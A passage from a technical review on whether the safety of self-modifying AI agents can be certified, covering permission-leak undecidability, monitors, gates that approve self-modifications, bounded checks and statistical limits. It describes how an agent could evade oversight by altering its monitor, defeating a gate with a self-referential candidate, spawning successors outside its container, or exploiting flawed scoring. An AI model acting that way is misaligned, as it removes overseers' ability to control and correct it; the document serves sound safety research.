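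They represent a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, if Sam creates two files, Code and Data, he becomes their owner and can then give Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

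They ask whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it. They call this a leak, although some leaks are intended, like the ones from Sam to Joe. An operator would first delete the trusted subjects from the table to avoid alarms about people who are allowed to share a right.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions:

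- Each square of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one along.
- A subject's rights over itself include one that stands for the symbol on its square. If the head is on that square, another right stands for the machine's internal state.
- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that checks for these rights and replaces them. When the head moves past the last square, the command creates a new subject.

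The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state, and whether it ever does is undecidable. The question can remain undecidable even when the set of commands is fixed. If those commands imitate a universal Turing machine, no algorithm can answer correctly for every starting table.

The question becomes decidable if every command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is unrealistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the proof of this result. The proof assumed that deleting a right could never help cause a leak, but under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and then granting it again counts as a leak. They corrected the proof, and the result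 stands. They also showed that the general question is undecidable under several other definitions. One of these concerns whether a particular subject can get a particular right over a particular object, which is probably what an operator would care about most.

If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no fast method for all cases. The question is also decidable for real computers, because they have limited room for new subjects, but Harrison and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it easy.

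Some systems are much easier to check. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes one from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

Individual systems can be easy as well. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file, and the only command that grants the right to read requires the person granting it to have that right already. At the start, nobody has it. So nobody ever will, no matter how many subjects and files the other commands create. (The file is very safe, if not very useful.)

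Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to look at restricted or individual cases anyway. An operator can also have the kernel refuse any command that would grant a particular right, just as it can refuse other forbidden operations.

### Plans, notes, weights, successors and monitors

A guarantee survives self-modification if it holds for every version the agent could become. What that requires depends on what the agent can change.

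An agent that changes only its plan may leave its software untouched. If the plan is text, proofs about the runtime and the kernel still apply, because the text is only an input. A result about the model also still holds if it covers every possible input, but a test with last week's plan doesn't show how the model will act on this week's. A plan that the computer executes directly is closer to Reiter's programs. Such a plan has finitely many versions if the agent can only rearrange a limited number of steps from a fixed list, but it is a growing program if the agent can keep adding steps.

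An agent that can write unlimited notes cannot be checked exhaustively, even if its code and weights never change. The notes are data, so editing them doesn't change the code, but they give the agent unlimited storage. A Turing machine also has fixed rules, and it gets its full power from an endless tape that it can write on. Limiting the size of the notes would make the number of configurations finite again, though still large.

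Retraining changes a network's weights but usually not how many it has. The model that edited its own weights in Fan and colleagues' experiment has 27 billion of them, so at 16 bits each it has 2<sup>432,000,000,000</sup> possible versions. Melo and colleagues' argument that a network with limited inputs can in principle be checked applies to every version, but a completed check or a test score covers only the weights that were checked or tested. Melo and colleagues' output filter works with any weights as long as the filter itself stays the same.

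An agent can also build a successor, and a program needs no special computing power to copy itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, as Baldan and colleagues state it, implies that for any computable rule that turns one program into another, some program behaves the same after the rule has changed it. The theorem can be used to write programs that reproduce their own text. Marion, in *From Turing machines to computer viruses*, describes a self-modifying machine whose offspring can run independently, and notes that none of this is new to the theory of computation. Analysis is still possible in some cases, such as the networks of self-modifying pushdown systems studied by Touili and Zhangeldinov, which can start new processes.

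Successors matter more for permissions. In Harrison and colleagues' table, a successor with its own permissions is a new subject, and being able to create unlimited subjects is part of what makes it undecidable whether a permission can leak. If the successor runs in its builder's container under its builder's permissions, the table gets no new row, and the container's limits apply to both. Those limits don't apply to a successor running on another computer.

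An agent that can alter its monitor is the most serious case, because it threatens enforcement as well as prediction. Schneider's results require a monitor that the program can't alter. One place to put such a monitor is the interpreter from the equivalence argument, which executes every instruction of every version of the program, so a check inside it applies to all of them. Language runtimes already enforce rules this way. But if the agent can write to the interpreter's memory, the interpreter becomes part of the self-modifying program, and the check has to move below it, for example to the kernel. If the agent can alter the kernel too, the only places left for the check are the virtual machine monitor and the hardware.

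### Which results survive

The table lists the main results, including those from the previous sections, with the premise that decides whether each one survives.

| Result | Premise | Does it survive self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Halting and Rice's theorem: no checker is always right | The checker must handle every program in a general language | Yes |
| Alfonseca and colleagues: harm is undecidable | The agent can run any program and has a harmful operation | Yes |
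| A proof or static check of one program | The text stays the same | Only if it covers every version the program can reach |
| Reiter: halting and equivalence of simple flowcharts are decidable | Every possible instruction is in the original text | Yes at a fixed size, but the proof doesn't cover growing programs |
| Exhaustive checking | Storage is limited, including storage for rewritable rules | Yes in principle, but each rewritable bit can double the work |
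| Touili and Ye: reachable configurations can be calculated | All possible rules are known in advance | Yes, until the program adds a rule that isn't on the list |
| Melo and colleagues: a neural network can be checked | The network and its inputs have a limited size | Yes, but new weights need a new check |
| Harrison and colleagues: permission leaks are undecidable | Commands can create subjects and combine several operations | Yes |
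| Harrison and colleagues: permission leaks are decidable | No command can create anything | Not if the agent can build successors with their own permissions |
| Schneider: a monitor can enforce safety properties | The monitor sees every relevant action, and the program can't alter it | Yes, if the monitor is out of the agent's reach |
| Cohen and colleagues: the boxed agent becomes unambitious | Nobody tampers with its computer | Not if the agent can edit its own code or weights |

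## Whether safety can be certified before each self-modification

A proof about one version of an agent may not cover the next, so the obvious precaution is a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification before it takes effect. Two papers from 2026 prove that no gate can be right about every program. Neither paper rules out a gate that is right about one particular agent, or one that errs only by rejecting good changes.

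### The persistence theorem

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a transition operator, a computable rule that takes the text of any program and produces the text of its next version. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the sequence of versions that an agent goes through. Safety can be any non-trivial property of what a program computes, as in Rice's theorem, except that a program that never answers anything must count as unsafe. His theorem covers transition operators that meet three conditions:

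- If two programs compute the same thing, their next versions also compute the same thing.
- A program that never answers has an unsafe next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

For any such transition operator, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next step leaves its safety status unchanged, that is, whether a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe.

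The proof applies Rice's theorem to this new property. The property is semantic because, by the first condition, whether a step preserves a program's status depends only on what the program computes. It is also non-trivial, because a program that never answers has it, being unsafe both before and after the step, while the safe program in the third condition lacks it. Therefore, no algorithm can decide the property.

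### Agents already known to be safe

Developers rarely need to classify every program. They have one agent that they have already checked, and they want to know whether its next version will be safe too. Gumbau Mezquita states as a corollary that no algorithm can decide this either, but the corollary doesn't follow from the theorem. (This objection and the examples below are original to this discussion, not taken from a published reply. They use only the definitions above.)

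He also sketches a second proof, which reuses the program from the proof of Rice's theorem. That program runs a Turing machine T and, if T stops, goes on to behave like *q*, which here is a safe program whose next version is unsafe. If T stops, the modification therefore changes the combined program from safe to unsafe. If T runs forever, the modification leaves its status unchanged, because a program that never answers is unsafe both before and after. The only hard part is finding out whether the program is safe now, since anyone who knows that it is can infer that T stops and that the next version will be unsafe.

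The same gap appears in the example meant to show that suitable transition operators exist. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every input. The next version keeps the old answer to the input 0 and runs forever on every other input, so every safe program becomes unsafe at the next step. If a program is known to be safe, an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is therefore always right about its next version.

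Different transition operators give different results. All three operators in this table meet the theorem's conditions, with the same definition of "safe" and whole numbers as inputs.

| What the next version does with an input *n* | When a safe program stays safe | Can an algorithm tell, for every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the old answer if *n* is 0, and otherwise runs forever | Never | Yes, by always predicting "unsafe" |
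| Adds *n* to the old answer if the old answer to 0 is 0, and otherwise runs forever | When its answer to 0 is 0 | Yes, by running the program on 0 |
| Ignores *n* and goes through the old answers to 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a 0 | When at least one of its answers is 0 | No |

The following program shows why the last case is undecidable. It takes a number *n*, runs T for *n* steps, and answers 0 if T has stopped by then and 1 if it hasn't. This program always answers, so it is safe. Its next version finds a 0 only if T eventually stops, so an algorithm that predicted the next version's safety would solve the halting problem.

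The corollary holds for some transition operators but not others. No single method works for all of them, even when the current version is known to be safe. What developers can learn in advance depends on how their agent can change.

### Agents that never stop changing

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. The middle row of the table gives a counterexample, which is also original to this report. The program initially answers 0 to every input, and after *t* steps it answers *t* × *n* to input *n*. What it computes changes at every step, but it is safe forever because its answer to 0 is always 0, so the rule never makes it run forever.

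This program isn't general, but it shows that a theorem about all programs doesn't settle what can be proved about one sequence of programs. A system can also change in a limited way that someone can reason about. Gumbau Mezquita accepts something close to this later in his paper, writing that the theorem does not apply if the agent may make only a small, fixed set of changes.

Engineers have built certified programs that change themselves. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) proves two such compilers correct. In one, the generated code can call the code generator, which may then alter the code that called it. The proof relies on an invariant that every step preserves, including the steps that rewrite code: the machine code in memory corresponds to the part of the source program translated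 so far, and the stored data and current position match too. The proof also allows for processors that may run an out-of-date cached instruction after the code has changed. The source language has only eight instructions, but a seven-line program in it can calculate a greatest common divisor.

This compiler changes its code without changing what the whole system computes, so Gumbau Mezquita would say it has stopped changing. A theorem prover called Milawa does change what it computes. It starts as a small proof checker, its kernel, which accepts only simple steps. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, it turns into a checker that accepts much larger steps, such as splitting a statement into cases. A later version can therefore accept a proof that the first would reject. Davis and Myreen, in a longer paper also called *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound*,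 explain that the kernel establishes that these extensions are sound as Milawa builds itself up. They also proved that the kernel itself is sound, down to the machine code of the system that runs it, so Milawa can never accept a proof of a false statement.

Milawa is a working program that changes its own behavior and has a proof covering those changes, although "safe" has a narrow meaning here and a proof checker's job is far simpler than an AI agent's.

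### A gate that accepts only improvements

In Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, a fixed rule determines the next version. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that may receive any program as the proposed next version. The gate compares the current agent *p* with a candidate *q* and must always decide whether to accept or reject *q*. It is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than *p*, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

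They prove that no gate is both, even with a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops on the input 0 with the output 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Suppose a sound and complete gate existed. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own text, so there is a candidate *q* that runs the gate on *p* and *q* and does the opposite of what the decision implies:

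- If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no better than the current agent.
- If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. The gate has rejected an improvement.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one program scores higher than another. It avoids the gap in the persistence corollary, because the current agent is completely known and only the candidate is in doubt. A gate meant to accept exactly the safe candidates fails in the same way, because some candidate is unsafe if accepted and safe if rejected. Knowing that the current agent is safe doesn't help, because the candidate can be any program.

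Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They then show that an easier task is also impossible. In this task, a search procedure only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the code that generates the list. In their construction, every proposal except the first is the current agent, unchanged. The first outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 if it doesn't. It is therefore an improvement only if the search doesn't return it, so the search always fails.

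Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and answers every question correctly with probability at least two thirds. Because it always finishes, it has only finitely many possible sequences of coin flips for each question. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

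Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. A gate that remembers earlier decisions behaves like a different gate in each state of its memory, and each of those also has a candidate that defeats it. The theorems don't cover a gate that asks a person, because a person's judgement isn't a computable procedure in the required sense. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated process, but it isn't evidence that people would judge the changes better.

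### Bounded checks and a falling true score

Both impossibility proofs rely on programs that may run for any length of time. In practice, developers set a time limit and consider a limited number of proposals. Moser and colleagues prove that under these limits a search can be sound and can find an improvement whenever one exists among the proposals it considers. The search limits how long each proposal can take to generate and how long it can run, and returns the first one that scores higher than the current agent. If both time limits are a million steps and there are 100 proposals, the search simulates at most 201 million steps. Moser and colleagues also supply proofs of this result and both impossibility theorems, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

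The self-referential candidate causes no trouble here, because it would have to run the whole search before answering. That takes longer than its time limit, so it scores 0.

The method extends to agents that interact with an environment, under stricter assumptions. The environment must have finitely many actions and observations, its probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions, and the agent must have a time limit for each step. An exact check goes through every possible history. With four possible observations at each step, there are up to about a million histories after ten steps and about 10<sup>18</sup> after thirty, so computing an exact score can be impractical even when it is possible in principle.

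The guarantee covers only the score measured within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. This is their construction for ten tasks, where the bounded score counts only correct answers given in time:

| Round | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
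| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate can't detect the loss because it had already counted that answer as a failure for being slow. Nothing in the sequence is self-referential or designed to fool the gate.

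A check with a long enough time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit in most rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. How fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to that schedule is an open question. The bounded score rose in every round, as the gate guaranteed. A gate that established safety itself at every step would likewise keep the agent safe, but it is dangerous to check a substitute for safety and assume that safety follows.

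### Restricting the permitted changes

Developers who can't judge every possible change can allow fewer changes. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for the weights of a neural network. Before any update, they calculate a region T around the current weights such that

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here θ′ is a possible setting of the weights, x is an input, y is the correct output, and φ measures how badly the model does. E is the average over the data. In the experiments, φ is the error rate on an earlier task, so with δ = 0.05, every setting in the region gets at least 95% of that task right.

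Training can then proceed by any method on any data. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the system moves them to the nearest point inside. Suppose the region allows one weight to range from 0.9 to 1.1 and another from −0.2 to 0.3. An update to 1.3 and 0.1 becomes 1.1 and 0.1. The model can keep changing its weights and its answers indefinitely, and one certificate covers every version. If there are several earlier tasks, the weights have to stay where all their regions overlap.

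The largest possible region is too hard to calculate, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for simple shapes such as boxes, which leave out some settings that would also be safe. They estimate the average from a limited sample of data, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. The region may also be too small to allow much learning. A region that contains only the current weights, for example, is safe but permits no updates. The team tested the method on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying hate speech, and on adapting a model to further languages. A developer must be able to measure the property, which is much easier for accuracy than for harm. For a self-modifying agent, every update must also go through the step that enforces the region. If the agent can change its weights another way, the certificate no longer applies.

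*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon, written in Lean, for running agents that can write programs and add them to their own tools. The system restricts what the new code can access, but not what it can compute. When an agent starts, the system creates a token for each of its permissions, such as access to one folder. Every operation on a file or the network requires the matching token as an input. A program's type, a description that the compiler checks, lists the tokens the program needs. The system can therefore reject a tool that requires excessive permissions without predicting what the tool would do.

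The same approach applies to successors. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it, and that no agent can grant itself permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that whether a permission can leak is undecidable in general, but the rules Eisenach and colleagues use are restrictive enough to allow a proof.

Eisenach and colleagues list what each guarantee depends on. The theorem about file access covers only the text of a path, so the system has to check links between folders while it runs. The compiler prevents programs from forging tokens, but nobody has proved that it always does. The theorem about new tools covers only the components that a program names directly, and it holds only if other parts of the system work correctly. A person can also widen an agent's permissions later. A tool that stays within its permissions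 can still do its job badly or misuse a folder it is allowed to change.

### Requiring a proof with each change

A gate that approves self-modifications can permit a wider range of them if each comes with a proof, because the gate only has to check the proof. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals.

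Such a gate is sound if the proof system is, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. An algorithm can list every change the gate would accept by trying all possible proofs in turn, but no algorithm can list every true improvement. Recognising an improvement under their simple score requires showing that the current program never outputs 1, which can mean showing that it runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted changes would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

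Rejecting a safe change is an acceptable error for containment, because it leaves the agent unchanged. But the agent may improve slowly or stop improving, particularly if safe changes need proofs that are too long to find or check. Developers also have to state the safety property precisely enough to prove it.

Certifying safety before each self-modification is easiest where the danger is physical. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses mathematical models that describe both a controller's decisions and the motion of whatever it controls. Each model comes with a statement that the system is safe and a script that generates a proof of it. An approved update produces a new model with its own safety statement and proof script. The agent can keep several possible models of its surroundings, act in a way that is safe under all of them, and discard those that its observations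 contradict. The guarantee depends on at least one remaining model being accurate.

Developers can also let an agent change itself without proving the changes safe, and require a proof of each result instead. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that prove mathematical theorems rewrite their own tools and methods. Each new version must first pass basic tests showing that it runs and returns output in the right form. Its proofs then count only if a fixed program outside the agent verifies them in Lean. An agent can therefore make itself worse at mathematics but can't get credit for a false proof. This applies the idea behind Melo and colleagues' output filter to a task where a computer can recognise a correct answer, which is possible for few of the tasks people give agents.

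### Halting until the new version passes

If the new version of an agent starts work before its safety check finishes, an unchecked agent is in control until then. Gumbau Mezquita calls this period the uncertified window. He proves that it always occurs unless the system waits for the result, and describes halting after each self-modification as the remedy. He also argues that nobody can redo the certification before the change, which is when anyone deciding whether to allow it would need the result.

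Checking a self-modification before it takes effect may be difficult or impossible, but for many kinds of change the timing does not seem to be the obstacle. A new version of an agent's software usually exists as a file before it runs, so developers can check it while the old version keeps working. Suppose an agent proposes a change every hour and each check takes 20 minutes. If new versions start at once, an unchecked version is in control a third of the time. If the agent works for an hour and then halts for the check, it is idle a quarter of the time. If the old version keeps working until the new one passes, the agent is never idle and no unchecked version runs, though each improvement arrives 20 minutes late.

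Waiting for a check is harder when a change takes effect as soon as the agent makes it. For example, a note the agent saves to memory may influence its next step. Developers could hold new notes separately until they are checked, but the agent would then have to work without them.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own software and includes a partial version of this rule. If a change raises the agent's score by more than a set threshold, the system holds it for review instead of activating it. This makes sense because an implausibly large gain may come from a flaw in the scoring. The system also rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its protected files, and it can restore any earlier version. Its developers still found that two of their scoring programs had been exploitable for a full round before they fixed them.

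*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that must pass a fixed set of checks before each release. Its developers rerun the old safety checks every time and record whether they still hold without modification. Each new check comes with deliberately broken models that it has to reject. This is useful because a check that can never fail gives the same result as one that has found nothing wrong. A computer has verified the most important safety properties on a model of the system, but the proof doesn't show that the running code matches the model.

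The value of a recheck also depends on whether it consists of tests or a proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers checks that look only at a program's answers to a finite set of inputs and pass it if they are all right. For any such check, he constructs a sequence of programs that pass at every stage but give wrong answers to other inputs. He takes this to be a limit on every check that finishes in finite time, but a check that reads the program's text can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if a program adds 1 to any whole number, we can tell from its text that it will always answer, without testing any numbers. His construction is therefore a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to proofs.

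### Certifying a limited number of steps

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agents that accept correction and shutdown and build only successors that do the same. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can modify an agent however they choose, no algorithm can always tell whether the modified agent will ever misbehave. The proof resembles the one about the HaltHarm program.

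Nayebi lists three responses: restricting the class of agents, accepting statistical guarantees, and using several layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the first in practice, although L3M restricts at least what its agents may add to themselves. He relies on the other two, and shows that the problem becomes manageable if it covers only a fixed number of steps, which he calls the horizon.

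With a finite horizon, a checker can simulate the agent and its environment and check for misbehaviour. The simulation includes any changes the agent makes to itself. An exact check has to follow every possible history, which again becomes impractical as the horizon grows. Nayebi instead uses random sampling, which takes far less time. The checker runs the simulation repeatedly, estimates how often the agent misbehaves, and reports "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter. It also adds random noise to each result, so the report reveals little about private data or the agent's weights.

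This test is weaker than the definition of safety it is meant to check, which requires the probability of misbehaviour within the horizon to be exactly zero. With a large sample, an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would almost always pass. The published proof guarantees only that the estimate is probably within one half of the true rate, so strictly speaking a report of "safe" rules out only failure rates of three quarters or more. More samples and a lower threshold would make the test much stricter, but no finite number of runs can distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one. The exact check is slow but does establish a probability of zero.

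Neither check covers anything after the horizon. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), like those in current safety tests. The self-modifying agent Hope ran for 161 days. To cover a run that long, its developers would have to stop it at the end of every horizon and check the agent, as modified by then, for the next one.

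## How much self-modification an imperfect gate can allow

Moser and colleagues show that for any gate, a program can be written to defeat it, but most proposed changes don't come from an adversary who has a copy of the gate. Developers may therefore settle for a gate that is usually right and ask how many mistakes it will make over thousands of changes. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that a gate that judges changes by their appearance must either keep accepting unsafe ones or reject almost all safe ones.

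### Two rates and a risk budget

Scrivens describes a gate by two rates:

- The false acceptance rate, δ, is the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of safe changes that it accepts.

Both rates can vary between proposals, so δ<sub>n</sub> and TPR<sub>n</sub> are their values at the *n*th proposal. Scrivens wants the sum of the δ<sub>n</sub> to be finite and the sum of the TPR<sub>n</sub> to be infinite. A gate that always accepts one unsafe change in 1,000 fails the first requirement, because it lets through about 1,000 of the first million unsafe proposals and the total keeps growing. A gate that rejects everything meets the first requirement but fails the second.

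If the δ<sub>n</sub> have a finite sum and none of them equals 1, the system has a nonzero chance of never accepting an unsafe change, however long it runs. The second requirement means that it never stops accepting safe changes. Scrivens counts every safe change as useful, although many achieve nothing.

### The bound on useful changes

The gates in question are classifiers. A classifier reduces each proposed change to a set of features and decides from those. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that whatever features a safe change has, some unsafe changes look the same. The gate then can't accept any group of safe changes without also accepting their unsafe lookalikes, and at every proposal

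TPR ≤ C · δ<sup>β</sup>

C and β depend on how different the safe and unsafe changes look, and β is between 0 and 1. In the next subsection's example, C is about 2.72 and β is two thirds. If that gate accepts one unsafe change in 1,000, it can accept at most 2.7% of the safe ones. If it accepts one unsafe change in a million, the limit is 0.027%, a hundred times lower.

To keep the total risk finite, the gate has to get stricter over time. Suppose δ<sub>n</sub> is 1/n<sup>2</sup>, which is one in 100 at the tenth proposal and one in 10,000 at the hundredth. The bound on TPR<sub>n</sub> then falls so fast that the TPR<sub>n</sub> add up to less than ten. Even if every proposal were safe and the gate ran forever, it would accept fewer than ten proposals on average. Scrivens proves that the sum of the TPR<sub>n</sub> is finite for every schedule that falls at least as fast as c/n<sup>p</sup>,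 where c is a constant and p is greater than 1.

Schedules that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n (ln n)<sup>2</sup>), are an exception. At the thousandth proposal, this schedule allows a false acceptance rate of about one in 48,000, whereas 1/n<sup>2</sup> allows one in a million. The looser limit lets the best possible classifier meet both requirements. Scrivens acknowledges this, but regards such schedules as edge cases and relies on a separate calculation for a limited number of proposals.

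### A million proposals

For N proposals and a total risk budget B, which is the sum of the δ<sub>n</sub>, the most that a classifier can accept is

U* = N × Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. Δ is the separation, which measures how far apart the safe and unsafe changes are on average, also in standard deviations. The formula assumes that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. With a million proposals, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the calculation goes like this:

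1. Divide the budget equally, which gives each proposal a false acceptance rate of one in a million. An equal division is best because each further bit of risk buys less acceptance than the one before.
2. Imagine that the gate gives every change a score, and safer-looking changes score higher. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.000001) is −4.75, so the pass mark has to be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change.
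3. Safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average, so the pass mark is only 3.75 above the average safe change. This is the −4.75 + 1 in the formula.
4. Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so 87 safe changes in a million reach the pass mark.
5. Multiply by a million proposals to get 87.

No other use of the same scores would do better. Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier, a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. A verifier that accepts half of the safe changes would accept 500,000.

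| Proposals | Most a classifier can accept | A verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

Both columns assume that every proposal is safe, so a realistic mixture would give smaller numbers. A budget of 1 also still allows considerable risk. If all million proposals were unsafe, the chance that at least one got through would be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a budget of 0.01, which cuts the classifier's useful changes from 87 to 2.

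The figure of one half in the verifier's column is an assumption about a gate that can prove things, while the 87 follows from a separation of 1. The same formula gives about 2,900 useful changes with a separation of 2 and about 40,000 with a separation of 3. At a separation of 4.75, the classifier allows as many useful changes as the verifier.

### Collecting more evidence

The separation isn't a fact of nature. If the safe and unsafe changes overlap because the tests are noisy, a developer can run more tests. Averaging 25 independent tests, each with a separation of 1, gives a separation of 5, and the ceiling for a million proposals rises from 87 to nearly 600,000. (This doesn't help if all 25 tests overlook the same danger.)

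*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that works this way. It accepts a change only if fresh test data show that the new version scores higher than the current one. This guards against changes that bring no improvement, but it guards against unsafe changes only if the score measures safety. The total allowance for error is 5%, and the *k*th test gets a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The first test may wrongly accept a change with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the tenth with 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%.

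As in Scrivens's analysis, this strictness means that some real improvements are rejected. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, each test can use at most 512 observations, and the proposed change is a small but real improvement. A test with a 5% allowance confirms it 29% of the time, but the tenth test in the sequence confirms it only 4.6% of the time. With the tenth test's smaller allowance and the same amount of data, no test could confirm it more than 14.6% of the time.

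Removing the cap on data changes the result. Their formula for the number of observations implies that an 80% chance of confirming the same improvement takes about 1,800 observations with a 5% allowance, 3,300 at the tenth test and 5,800 at the thousandth. A gate whose tests grow at this rate could keep its total risk finite and go on accepting improvements of that size for as long as they turned up. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a gate with a finite total allowance accepts only finitely many changes, even on a slow schedule, if there is a cap on how strongly the evidence from each test can favour a change. But the proof doesn't usefully indicate when the last acceptance will come, because its limit on the number of acceptances is 2<sup>512</sup> times the allowance for 512 yes-or-no observations.

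They tested the gate on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, a simple program trained three copies of the current version further, each at a different preset learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and proposed the copy that did best on a set of development images. The gate then compared the proposed version with the current one on random draws from a separate pool of images. The first change looked good on the development images, and in 25,000 draws the new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second change also looked slightly better on the development images, but only the new version was right on 401 draws and only the old one on 405, so the gate rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show how often such a gate makes mistakes.

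### What the verifier certifies

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version of the system already known to be safe. In the simplest example, a small neural network with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot past obstacles. The margin *m* is the closest the robot comes to any obstacle in a fixed set of test journeys. The constant L is the most that its path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. A change smaller than *m*/L moves the path by less than *m*, so the robot can't hit anything on those journeys. The verifier accepts every change within that distance of the starting point and rejects the rest. Scrivens calls it a ball verifier because the accepted versions form a ball around the starting point.

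*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports experiments with both kinds of gate. All eighteen classifiers failed to meet both requirements together, including two that had classified their training examples perfectly. Seventeen accepted unsafe changes at a rate that never fell far enough, and the other rejected every change after the 42nd step. The ball verifier accepted all 500 changes without a mistake.

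The two results come from changes of very different sizes. For the robot, *m* was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The classifiers judged random changes with a typical length of about 0.155, over twenty times the radius. At that size the verifier accepts fewer than one change in a million, so it would do worse than the classifier with 87. It accepted all 500 changes only when they were thirty times smaller. Every change that small falls inside the ball, where all changes are safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well.

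The number of accepted changes also overstates how much modification the verifier allows. Every version it accepts is within 0.0073 of the starting point, so 500,000 accepted changes would be 500,000 slight variations on one controller. A directed search inside that ball improved the robot's performance by about 3%. To go further, the system has to stop, check its new position thoroughly, and draw a new ball there. Ten rounds of this improved performance by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens tabulates, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. A simulated arm's margin roughly doubled over ten rounds as its performance improved. When obstacles surrounded the arm, the margin fell almost to zero, and in one of five runs the verifier accepted six unsafe changes out of 400.

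A sound verifier can't do that, but this one used a value of L estimated from samples. For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated values that provably hold. At the largest size, the proven radius was more than 700 times smaller than the estimated one.

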